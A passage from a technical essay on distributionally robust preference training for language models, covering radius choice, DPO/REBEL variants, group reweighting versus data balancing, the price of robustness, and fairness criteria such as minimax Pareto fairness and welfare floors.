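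A fixed radius changes the solution that training approaches. In the earlier example of an 80% majority, a total variation radius of 0.1 lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.85. The standard error of this robust margin is about 0.06 with 1,000 labels and about 0.03 with 4,000, so more data make the margin more precise but don't move it back toward 1.39. The lower margin is appropriate if preferences may really shift by 10 percentage points, but otherwise it is a permanent error.

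This effect disappears if the radius shrinks quickly enough. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet and Shapiro, 2023) distinguishes three regimes by how fast the radius shrinks. According to Kuhn and colleagues' summary of the result, the effect of robustness is negligible compared with sampling error when the radius shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. A chi-squared radius enters the loss through its square root, so its equivalent threshold is $1/n$.

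### A radius small enough to learn quickly

Sahu and Wells studied these rates for REBEL, a 2024 alternative to PPO. REBEL takes two responses to a prompt and trains the policy so that the difference between their log-probability changes matches the difference in their rewards. Their method, DRO-REBEL, replaces the average squared error of this regression with its worst case over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball.

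Their main theorem bounds the parameter error by a constant times $n^{-1/2}$ plus a constant times $\sqrt{\Delta_n}$, where $\Delta_n$ limits the gap between the robust loss and the ordinary loss. To get the fast rate of $n^{-1/2}$, the gap must shrink like $1/n$. The table compares the radii that achieve this with the radii that cover the sampled population, leaving out constants:

| Distance | Radius for coverage | Radius for the fast rate | Both at *n* = 10,000 |
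|---|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | 0.0001 and 0.00000001 |
| Total variation | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | 0.01 and 0.0001 |
| Wasserstein, 30 dimensions | *n*^(−1/30) | 1/*n* | 0.74 and 0.0001 |
| Smoothed Wasserstein | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | 0.01 and 0.0001 |

Smoothed versions of the Wasserstein distance add random noise to both distributions or to the transport plan, which removes the dependence on dimension.

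At the fast-rate radius in the first row, the chi-squared penalty is 0.0001 standard deviations of the loss. The theorem thus shows that a robust method learns as quickly as an ordinary one when its adversary has almost no effect. Sahu and Wells acknowledge this trade-off and call it "no free lunch". They list it among the results they prove, but in their discussion they only hypothesize that $n^{-1/4}$ is the best rate for a ball that contains the true distribution.

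Their simulation appears to support the hypothesis. They trained a simple policy on groups of data, setting the chi-squared radius by Pearson's rule at the 50%, 90% and 95% levels. The resulting chi-squared balls contained the true shares about as often as intended, and the parameter error fell at roughly $n^{-1/4}$. With a radius proportional to $1/n^2$, the error fell at nearly $n^{-1/2}$, but the balls usually did not contain the true shares. At 16,000 examples, enlarging the radius steadily improved coverage and raised the excess worst-case risk. The 90% and 95% radii were near the point where the excess risk began to climb steeply.

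But a simple argument suggests that the slow rate is not inevitable. A small chi-squared ball adds $\sqrt\rho\,s(\theta)$ to the average loss, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. Suppose this moves the best parameters by a distance $D$. The average loss then rises by at least $\frac12cD^2$, where $c$ measures its curvature, while $s$ falls by at most $bD$, where $b$ limits how quickly the losses change. The move is worthwhile only if $\frac12cD^2\le\sqrt\rho\,bD$, so

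$$D\le\frac{2b\sqrt\rho}{c}.$$

With $\rho$ proportional to $1/n$, this distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as fast as the sampling error. Sahu and Wells assume both the curvature and the limit on how quickly losses change, so the slower rate in their simulation should not persist as the dataset grows.

A revised version of their paper is more favorable to robustness. It reports fast rates for REBEL with Wasserstein and KL sets and concludes that robustness in that setting "carries no statistical efficiency cost". It offers only a conjecture for DPO-based methods, whereas the original version stated fast-rate theorems for WDPO and KLDPO with vanishing radii.

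The trained models did not use vanishing radii. Sahu and Wells trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's preferences and tested them on Anthropic's HH comparisons. They counted a win when training had raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's:

| Win rate on HH (%) | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
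| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Robustness added 2 to 4 points to REBEL, with reported errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points on each figure. The experiments used fixed robustness settings, so the fast-rate theorems do not explain these gains.

### Rules that developers use

KLDPO fixes a temperature and WDPO fixes a penalty, so neither sets the radius directly, but a developer can calculate KLDPO's radius from the weights it gives the preference pairs. In the earlier example with 900 well-ordered pairs and 100 badly ordered ones, a temperature of 1 raised the badly ordered pairs' share of the weight from 10% to 45%, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.41. At a temperature of 0.1, those 100 pairs get nearly all the weight and the radius is 2.30.

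The effect of a given radius also depends on batch size. In any batch of $n$ comparisons with $n$ below 20, a KL radius of 3.00 exceeds $\ln n$, so the adversary can put all the weight on one comparison. The developer may have chosen 3.00 to protect a group that makes up 5% of the data, but a batch of eight contains nobody from that group 66% of the time.

For uncertain rewards, Wang and colleagues calibrate a base radius on a pilot sample by measuring the proxy's errors against their stronger reward model. The radius limits the sum of the proxy's errors over a prompt's responses, rescaled to a group of 16. An average error of 0.5 per response in the pilot would therefore suggest a radius of 8, while their default of 40 corresponds to an average error of 2.5. Comparing the two models requires putting their scores on a common scale, and errors that both models share don't appear in the difference.

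The pilot also covers only responses from early in training. Wang and colleagues therefore let the radius grow as the policy $\pi$ moves away from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\delta(x)=\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

They justify this with an inequality for the proxy's absolute error $h$, which holds for every $\lambda>0$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda h}]\Big).$$

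The second term depends only on the starting policy, so it acts as a constant, and $\alpha$ replaces $1/\lambda$. The KL divergence sets the radius but does not directly penalize the policy for moving.

Suppose the proxy is wrong by 2 on 1% of the starting policy's responses and right on the rest. The average error starts at 0.02. Choosing the best $\lambda$ for each KL divergence, we find that the average error can reach 0.71 at a divergence of 1 and 1.85 at a divergence of 4. It can never exceed 2, but the linear rule keeps enlarging the radius as the divergence grows. The rule also gives the same radius to a policy that has learned to answer politely and one that has learned to exploit the proxy if their KL divergences from the starting policy are equal.

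### Which users should the validation set represent?

Developers often train at several radii and keep the model that does best on validation data. If those data come from the training population, as they did when Jian and Yang tuned TPO, the validation score doesn't measure protection against a shift.

In the opening example of a company with two user groups, policy 1 wins if group B supplies 20% of the validation comparisons, policy 2 wins if it supplies half, and policy 3 wins if only the worse-served group counts. Choosing a validation set therefore replaces choosing a radius, and is no easier to justify.

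If the company knows its future users' proportions, it can weight the training data to match and may not need an adversary. Otherwise, it can look for evidence of how much they vary by sampling recent requests, asking the users who sent them for preferences, and measuring how the mix changed from month to month. If coding requests rose from 20% to 30% in a year, the shift would have a chi-squared distance of 0.06, a KL divergence of 0.03 and a total variation distance of 0.10. The company can also leave each country's comparisons out of training in turn and evaluate on that country. This shows how well each radius generalizes to an unfamiliar population, although the omitted countries may resemble the rest more closely than future users will.

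Using the uncertainty set to test the choice of radius is circular. If the developer scores each model by its worst case over its own training ball, radius zero always scores best, because enlarging the ball can never improve the worst case. Scoring every model over the same large ball favors models trained on that ball.

Trying many radii on a small validation set can also lead the developer to pick one that scored well by chance. With 600 comparisons and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. If 20 equally good radii had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 3.7 points above the true accuracy on average. Using the same comparisons for every radius reduces this bias but does not remove it, so the developer needs a separate test set to measure the gain from the chosen radius.

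## When the worst-case objective changes nothing

Sometimes a developer who tries every radius finds no gain, because the worst-case objective has the same solution as the ordinary average. This can happen when the developer scores models by counting errors, or when the model is large enough to fit every training example.

### Counting errors

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that a divergence ball ranks classifiers by worst-case error rate in the same order as their ordinary error rates. The proof also covers preference accuracy, because a policy orders each pair either correctly or incorrectly. It has four steps:

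1. Every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, so the adversary gains nothing by preferring one error to another. Divergences are convex, so equal weights on all the errors, and equal weights on all the correct answers, use up the least of the radius.
2. The adversary therefore only decides how much weight to move from correct answers to errors. The worst-case error rate depends on the ordinary error rate $p$ and the radius, whichever examples the model gets wrong.
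3. Take a second model with a higher error rate. To bring it to the first model's worst-case error rate, the adversary needs a smaller relative change in the weights, which costs less divergence.
4. The adversary can use the rest of the radius to push the second model's error rate higher still.

For a chi-squared ball, the bound derived earlier gives a worst-case error rate of $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$. At a radius of 0.25, an error rate of 10% becomes 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. The worst-case rate keeps rising with the ordinary rate until it reaches 100%, which at this radius happens when the ordinary rate is 80%. Below that point, a developer who chooses $\beta$ or a checkpoint by worst-case preference accuracy over such a ball will make the same choice as one who uses average accuracy.

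Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for the smooth loss that training minimizes instead of an error count. With unlimited data and a model that can treat every input separately, the robust solution still predicts the majority's label. In the earlier example of an 80% majority, KLDPO at a temperature of 1 lowered the implied preference to 67%, which is still above one half. A classifier's decision stays the same because it depends only on the sign of the margin, but a policy's probabilities also depend on the margin's size. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about a million and KLDPO by about 1,000.

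Real models share parameters between inputs, so errors on one input can affect the answer to another. For that case, Hu and colleagues show that any solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a loss that rises more steeply on badly handled examples. For KLDPO, this loss is $\tau e^{\ell/\tau}$, because multiplying each gradient by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ gives the gradient of $\tau e^{\ell/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$ it equals $1+e^{-m}$, the exponential loss plus a constant. Apart from the effects of minibatches, KLDPO at that temperature is therefore ordinary training on the exponential loss, which AdaBoost also minimizes and which is more sensitive to outliers than DPO's loss.

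Group structure can break the equivalence, because the worst case then depends on which groups the errors fall in. Suppose one model gets 5% of group A and 35% of group B wrong, while another gets 22% of each wrong. If the groups are the same size, training against a ball over individual examples favors the first model, whose average error is 20%. Training against an adversary that can only reweight whole groups may favor the second. In an experiment with linear classifiers on income data, Hu and colleagues measured average error rates of 15.3% with ordinary training and 15.4% with a KL ball over examples. When the proportions of high and low earners shifted adversarially, both error rates rose to 30.4%. Training against an adversary that reweighted the two classes as wholes lowered this to 19.1% but raised the average error to 18.7%.

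### Models that fit every example

In the earlier experiment with celebrity photographs, Group DRO did not help once the model fit all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same comparison on the bird photographs and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. The table shows accuracy in the worst group on test data, in percent:

| | Birds, ordinary | Birds, Group DRO | Celebrities, ordinary | Celebrities, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
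|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

At standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, and Group DRO had an advantage only on the birds. The strong penalty prevented a perfect fit, so each method had to give up some accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group training accuracy fell to 40.4% with ordinary training but only to 93.4% with Group DRO.

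Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the weights stop mattering. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss. Their theorems cover fixed group weights, most divergence-ball methods and Group DRO. In the simplest case, a linear model has more parameters than training examples and minimizes squared error. Each gradient step adds some combination of the examples' input vectors to the parameters. If those vectors are linearly independent, only one reachable parameter setting fits every label, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero must end there.

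The weights do change how quickly training reduces the error on each example. Suppose two examples each depend on a separate parameter. With small steps, the error on an example of weight $q$ falls to a fraction $e^{-qt}$ of its initial value after training time $t$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. At $t=2$, equal weights of 0.5 leave 37% of both errors, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leave 17% and 82%. At $t=50$, less than 1% of either error remains under both weightings.

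For wide neural networks trained on squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that the difference between weighted and ordinary training disappears as the width grows. The proof assumes a small learning rate, unlimited training time and example weights that settle at positive values. Mild regularization does not restore the difference. If the regularized model's training error can still fall below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from the ordinary model's by an amount on the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$. In an example with a linear model and six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed example weights and Group DRO reached the same parameters when the penalty coefficient was 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the three methods reached different parameters, but none fit the data perfectly.

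The logistic loss that DPO uses has no finite minimum when a model can fit every label, so the parameters keep growing during training. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the direction of the parameters approaches that of the classifier with the largest minimum margin, however the training examples are weighted. This result applies to DPO with a log-linear policy if the feature differences of the comparisons are linearly independent. They could not extend the result to unregularized neural networks because their approximation fails as the parameters grow.

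### Changing the shape of the loss

At large margins, DPO's loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ on a pair has the same effect as a shift in its margin:

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

If the loss falls exponentially with the margin $m$, a weight of 100 is equivalent to shifting the margin by 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. If the loss instead falls like $1/m^2$, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin is. Zhai and colleagues recommend polynomial losses like this because the weights still affect the final classifier. They also discuss losses that adjust each group's outputs. Multiplying the outputs changes the final solution, while adding a constant changes only how training reaches it.

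A finite target margin, like those in IPO and in TPO's label-flip loss, stops margins from growing but does not by itself make the weights affect the solution. IPO minimizes squared error, so the theorem for linear models applies to it. If a log-linear policy can reach the target on every pair, every weighting leads to the same solution. The policy in Ramesh and colleagues' synthetic experiments had only four parameters for 300 comparisons, so it could not reach the target on every pair, and the group weights had a lasting effect. Their language model experiment used a model with two billion parameters and about 2,500 survey questions. A model of that size might fit every training comparison if trained long enough.

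### Balancing the data

Even when group weights help, a developer may not need an adversary to choose them. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared Group DRO with two simple methods. One samples every group equally often. The other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, added to the other three:

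| | Celebrities | Birds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling, while discarding examples averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude a method for MultiNLI, where the misleading cue, a negation word, appears in only a small part of the data. Discarding examples there leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs.

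Discarding examples loses 1.5 points under weak regularization, while Group DRO loses 10.3. This fits the theory, because the model never has to fit a discarded example, whereas an example with a small positive weight still affects the final solution. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

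The baseline also needs careful tuning. Sagawa and colleagues reported 47.8% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on the celebrity photographs after choosing the penalty and stopping point by validation accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues, who also tuned the learning rate and batch size, reached 79.7%. In their experiments, the validation labels mattered more than the objective. When they chose settings by average rather than worst-group accuracy, Group DRO fell to 65.6%, below ordinary training tuned for the worst group.

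Choosing the best of many prompts can create an apparent gain, just as choosing among many radii can. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studied this in prompt optimization, which searches for a better prompt without retraining the model. On CivilComments, the worst group's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. On a multilingual dataset, accuracy improved in Amharic, but another group then had the lowest score, which masked the improvement. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that started out worst.

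### Short runs, conflicting labels and the KL term

Preference training usually lasts one to a few epochs, so theorems about unlimited training can't tell us whether the weights matter in practice. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on held-out judgments rose from 40.3% before DPO to 49.5% after two epochs and only 50.5% after five. If a developer stops after two epochs, the weights may still have a large effect. But a robust run and an ordinary run of equal length can then differ mainly in how far each has progressed, so each needs its own stopping point.

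That stopping point is hard to choose. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest DPO evaluation loss did not have the best win rate. The paper rules out early stopping on the grounds that developers cannot monitor win rates during training, but they can if they spend the resources to generate and judge responses at several checkpoints.

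Weights have a more lasting effect when people label the same pair in opposite ways, as in the example of the 80% majority. But when each pair has only one label, a large network may memorize every label, including the mistakes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several DPO datasets with an independent reward model, which scored the rejected response higher in a non-negligible number of pairs.

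*RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of 227 annotators was and weighted their labels accordingly. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% under plain DPO to 41.1%. Weights can therefore change a policy trained on real disagreements. But this method gives less weight to some annotators instead of giving more weight to high losses. The experiment also had no baseline with a tuned $\beta$ or a different run length.

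The KL term does not prevent DPO from fitting every label. Ramesh and colleagues note that DPO tends to drive the preferred response's probability toward one despite this term. To reach a margin of 5, the policy must widen the log-probability gap between the two responses by 50 at $\beta=0.1$ but by only 5 at $\beta=1$. A higher $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, but the losses also approach zero after a smaller change in the policy, which leaves less for an adversary to reweight.

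*Antislop* (2025) compared a higher $\beta$ with a different loss when training Gemma 3 12B to avoid overused phrases. Plain DPO reached only 40% preference accuracy before the model degraded substantially. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduced the damage but made the model 15.9% less effective at suppressing the phrases. The paper's own loss, which switches off once the preferred token leads by a set margin, reached nearly 100% accuracy with little damage. That loss also ties the model's outputs to the reference model's in other ways, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gain.

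### Recent comparisons with simpler changes

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, included a reweighting baseline in their study of reward models for users with different preferences. The table shows accuracy in percent on two datasets. P-RLHF is a method that gives the reward model information about the user:

| | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
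|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Reweighting appears to help minorities much more than the ordinary loss does, but P-RLHF achieves most of that gain. When the reweighted model also had information about users, reweighting added only 3 points. PAFO, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains a single model to imitate them all, did better than reweighting for both groups. The table has no Group DRO results, so it does not show whether an adversary would find better weights.

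*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compared several changes to DPO on three win-rate measures. Correcting for label flips with rDPO, or adjusting $\beta$ during training, changed the scores by between −1.2 and +0.7 points. Giving pairs different target margins raised them by 2.2 to 3.8 points, but in the paper's other comparisons, adjusting $\beta$ also raised scores by up to 3.7 points. An added target margin acts like a weight on pairs that the policy has already learned well, so these gains suggest that even changes to the path training takes can matter in a short run.

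Replacing the loss can help as much as adding an adversary. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), the revised version of Sahu and Wells's paper, REBEL without an adversary improved on DPO about as much as KLDPO did.

None of these studies compares a worst-case preference method with resampling, early stopping and a tuned $\beta$ together. A developer can still check whether reweighting the groups would have much effect by measuring each group's loss on both training and held-out comparisons. If the training losses are 0.02 and 0.03 but the held-out losses are 0.40 and 0.90, reweighting will do little, because a pair with a training loss of 0.02 has a DPO gradient factor of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. The group with the higher held-out loss is more likely to benefit from additional comparisons, an earlier stopping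 point or stronger regularization.

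## What average helpfulness is given up

When a worst-case objective changes the trained model, it usually improves the worst cases and makes others worse. The resulting drop in average performance on the nominal distribution is called the price of robustness. If $\pi_0$ is the policy with the highest average helpfulness $A$, and a robust method chooses $\pi_\rho$ at radius $\rho$, the drop is $A(\pi_0)-A(\pi_\rho)$. It is 0.08 for policy 2 in the opening two-group example.

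A robust policy is over-pessimistic when it guards against a larger shift than the one that occurs, and so scores lower than a policy trained with a smaller radius would have. Suppose an ordinary policy scores 0.80 on a company's current requests and a robust one scores 0.74, a loss of 0.06. Medical questions then become more common, and the ordinary policy falls to 0.70 and the robust one to 0.73. The robust policy now scores higher than the ordinary one, but a policy trained with a smaller radius would have scored 0.76, so the loss from over-pessimism is 0.03. The company can measure the first loss before release, but it can measure the loss from over-pessimism only after it sees the shift.

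### When groups do not have to trade off

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, derive a formula that shows where the price comes from. They assume unlimited data and a model that can treat every input separately. The average log loss of group $g$ then has two parts:

$$L_g=\mathbb E[H(p_g)]+\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,h)],$$

where $p_g$ is the group's own distribution of answers to an input, $H$ is its entropy, and $h$ is the model's prediction. The first part comes from disagreement within the group, and no model can remove it. The second is the cost of sharing a prediction with other groups. It can be zero for every group at once if the groups answer alike, or if the input reveals which group the person belongs to. One model is then best for everyone, and the price is zero.

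Otherwise the price is unavoidable. Take the earlier case in which 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer response 1, and B supplies 20% of the comparisons:

| | Predicted preference for response 1 | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76% | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Worst-group training | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Model told the user's group | 90% for A, 20% for B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

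The worst-group solution predicts a 50% chance that either response is preferred, as it would for any two groups whose majorities disagree. The difference between the groups' losses is proportional to the log-odds of the prediction, so the losses are equal only at 50%. In DPO, this prediction corresponds to a margin of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. If the developer knows the user's group, telling the model improves both the average and worst-group losses.

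A robust method sometimes raises the average as well as the worst case. By definition no policy has a higher average than $\pi_0$, so the baseline was then not $\pi_0$. It may have overfitted, stopped at the wrong point or used a poor $\beta$, as probably happened in Xu and colleagues' tests with ArmoRM. Comparing the two models' average losses helps to identify the cause. If the robust model's loss is higher on the training data but lower on held-out data, robust training acted as a regularizer. If its loss is lower on both, the ordinary run was poorly optimized.

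### Levelling down

Suppose a screening test finds 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B. A developer who has to close the gap can lower the test's sensitivity for group A to 80%. The test then misses ten more cancers in every hundred in group A and finds no more in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down and illustrate it with cancer screening in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many fairness measures cause it, and that reporting only the gap between groups hides who was harmed.

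The objection is much older in philosophy, and egalitarians have a reply. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, treats equality as a matter of comparative fairness, meaning that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Levelling down removes that unfairness, so it makes the outcome better in one respect. But Temkin adds that any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, for whom equality is one ideal among several. An egalitarian can therefore judge that the harm to group A outweighs the gain in fairness, and reject the change to the cancer test. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) describes this appeal to pluralism as the standard response when the objection is about what one ought to do.

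The reply matters more in practice when people compete. If an assistant writes better job applications for group A than for group B, and both apply for the same jobs, A's advantage harms B directly. A preference dataset would not record that harm, because each labeler judges only the responses to one prompt.

Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize measures that require equal results, which a worst-group objective does not require. Making the test worse for group A does nothing for group B, so the objective gives no reason to do it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that minimax fairness increases harm to other groups only when that is necessary to help the worst-off one. But a worst-group objective also gives no credit for serving a better-off group well, and under it any gain for the worst-off group, however small, outweighs any loss to the better-off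 one.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez and colleagues repair the first weakness. One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. A model that no other dominates is Pareto-efficient, and they say that it does "no unnecessary harm". Minimax Pareto fairness picks the efficient model with the smallest worst-group loss. Consider four models:

| | Loss, A | Loss, B |
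|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Model 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If only the first three models are available, they tie under the worst-group objective, and a rule that requires equal losses selects model 3. Minimax Pareto fairness selects model 1, which dominates the other two. Martinez and colleagues prove that an equal-loss model is never better for any group than the minimax Pareto fair one. If a policymaker still insists on equality, the developer can afterwards degrade the fair model's results for the better-off groups, which makes the harm visible.

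Minimax Pareto fairness still has the second weakness. Once model 4 is available, the method picks model 4, because no other model dominates it and its worst loss is the lowest. This choice more than triples group A's loss to lower group B's by 0.01.

Developers can get an efficient model without searching for dominated ones, because any model that minimizes a weighted average of the group losses is efficient if every weight is positive. Group DRO's exponential update can push a group's weight so close to zero that training does almost nothing to keep that group's loss down. Ramesh and colleagues propose mixing fixed weights with the adversary's, which prevents this if every group has a positive fixed weight and the adversary does not fully control the final weights.

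Efficiency alone still leaves many models to choose from. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares the points that different fairness criteria select on the frontier of efficient models. In the next example, the two groups are equally large. The starting model has losses of 0.60 for A and 0.90 for B, and the lowest achievable losses are 0.20 and 0.80:

| | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst regret | Smallest improvement | Smallest share of possible improvement |
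|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | **0.57** | 0.89 | **0.09** | 0.01 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.20 | **0.06** | **50%** |
| Model 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | **0.80** | 0.38 | 0.02 | 5% |

Group DRO picks model 3, which gives up 0.12 in average helpfulness. The two criteria based on improvement pick model 2, which gives up 0.05, and minimax regret picks model 1, which gives up nothing. All three models are efficient, so the amount given up depends on what the developer thinks each group is owed: a low loss, a result near its own best, or a fair share of the improvement.

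### Floors for every group

One answer is that each group is owed an acceptable minimum. Temkin discusses the philosopher Roger Crisp's case in which fine wine can go either to ten rich people, raising their welfare from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising theirs from 90 to 92. A max-min rule favors the ten. Crisp holds that priority for the worse-off ends once their lives are good enough, so the wine should go to the 10,000, who would benefit more in total. Temkin rejects that cutoff but agrees that egalitarians need not give the ten absolute priority. A group that a chatbot serves slightly less well than another may be in a similar position to the ten.

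A welfare floor applies this idea. The developer maximizes average welfare subject to a minimum for each group:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_g w_gU_g(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_g(\pi)\ge b_g\;\text{ for every } g.$$

Here $U_g$ is the group's welfare, $w_g$ its weight in the average and $b_g$ its floor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that levelling down becomes impossible when an egalitarian criterion also includes a baseline threshold for each group. The threshold has to be a minimum, however. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule requiring the same share of each group to be above a threshold can be met by lowering that share in every group.

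*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out the solution when people's utilities are linear in a fixed list of features. It measures a person's welfare relative to choosing randomly between the two responses, so the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry reward cancels. A model's "impact" is the average features its choices deliver, compared with random choice. A person's welfare is the sum of these features, each multiplied by that person's preference weight for it. The possible impacts form a convex set, so maximizing average welfare subject to floors is a linear optimization problem.

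The solution is an ordinary weighted average in which group $g$ has weight $w_g+\eta_g$. The extra weight $\eta_g$ is zero unless the floor is binding, meaning that the group would otherwise fall below it. An adversary, by contrast, can keep adding weight to the worst group as long as it remains the worst. The extra weight is also the rate at which average welfare falls as the group's floor rises. If $\eta_g$ is 0.3, raising the floor by 0.01 lowers average welfare by about 0.003. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best attainable average is concave in the floors, so each equal increase in a floor lowers the average by at least as much as the one before.

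Max-min is the special case in which every floor equals the highest minimum that any model can guarantee to all groups. Only max-min solutions meet those floors, and maximizing the average selects an efficient one. Lower floors allow a higher average. In the opening two-group example, any floor above 0.20 and up to 0.60 selects policy 2, so a developer can avoid policy 3 by not requiring the last 0.01 of the guaranteed minimum.

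Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language-model responses. They described the responses by 15 interpretable features and fitted separate preferences for each of 2,387 annotators. Both the model with the highest average welfare and standard RLHF left some annotators worse off than random choice would. Floors removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of annotators with binding floors accounted for most of this loss.

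Those few annotators may have unusual needs, or their preferences may be badly estimated. An individual floor protects a person's fitted preferences even if they reflect careless answers, while a group floor averages out some of those errors. The fitted strength of a preference also depends on how consistently the person chose, so the average gives consistent annotators more influence. A floor at the level of random choice avoids this because it depends only on whether welfare is positive. The researchers computed the best impacts directly, without training a language model to achieve them.

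Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, connect floors to the usual KL-regularized objective. They maximize the utility of a target population while keeping a protected group above a minimum. For a given multiplier $\eta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r_{\text{pop}}(x,y)+\eta\,r_{\text{prot}}(x,y))/\beta},$$

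so with one protected group the search is over a single number. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and $\beta=0.1$. The population's reward is 0.2 for response 1 and 0 for response 2, and the protected group's is 0 and 1. Without a floor, the policy gives response 1 88% of the time, and the protected group's average reward is 0.12. A floor of 0.5 needs $\eta=0.2$, which makes the two responses equally likely. The population's average reward falls from 0.18 to 0.10.

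Both rewards are estimated from comparisons, so a policy that meets the floor under the estimated rewards may miss it in practice. Latham and Moharrami prove high-probability bounds on the size of the violation. A developer could set the training floor above the intended floor by that margin, but this would further reduce average helpfulness.

### Measuring each group against its own best

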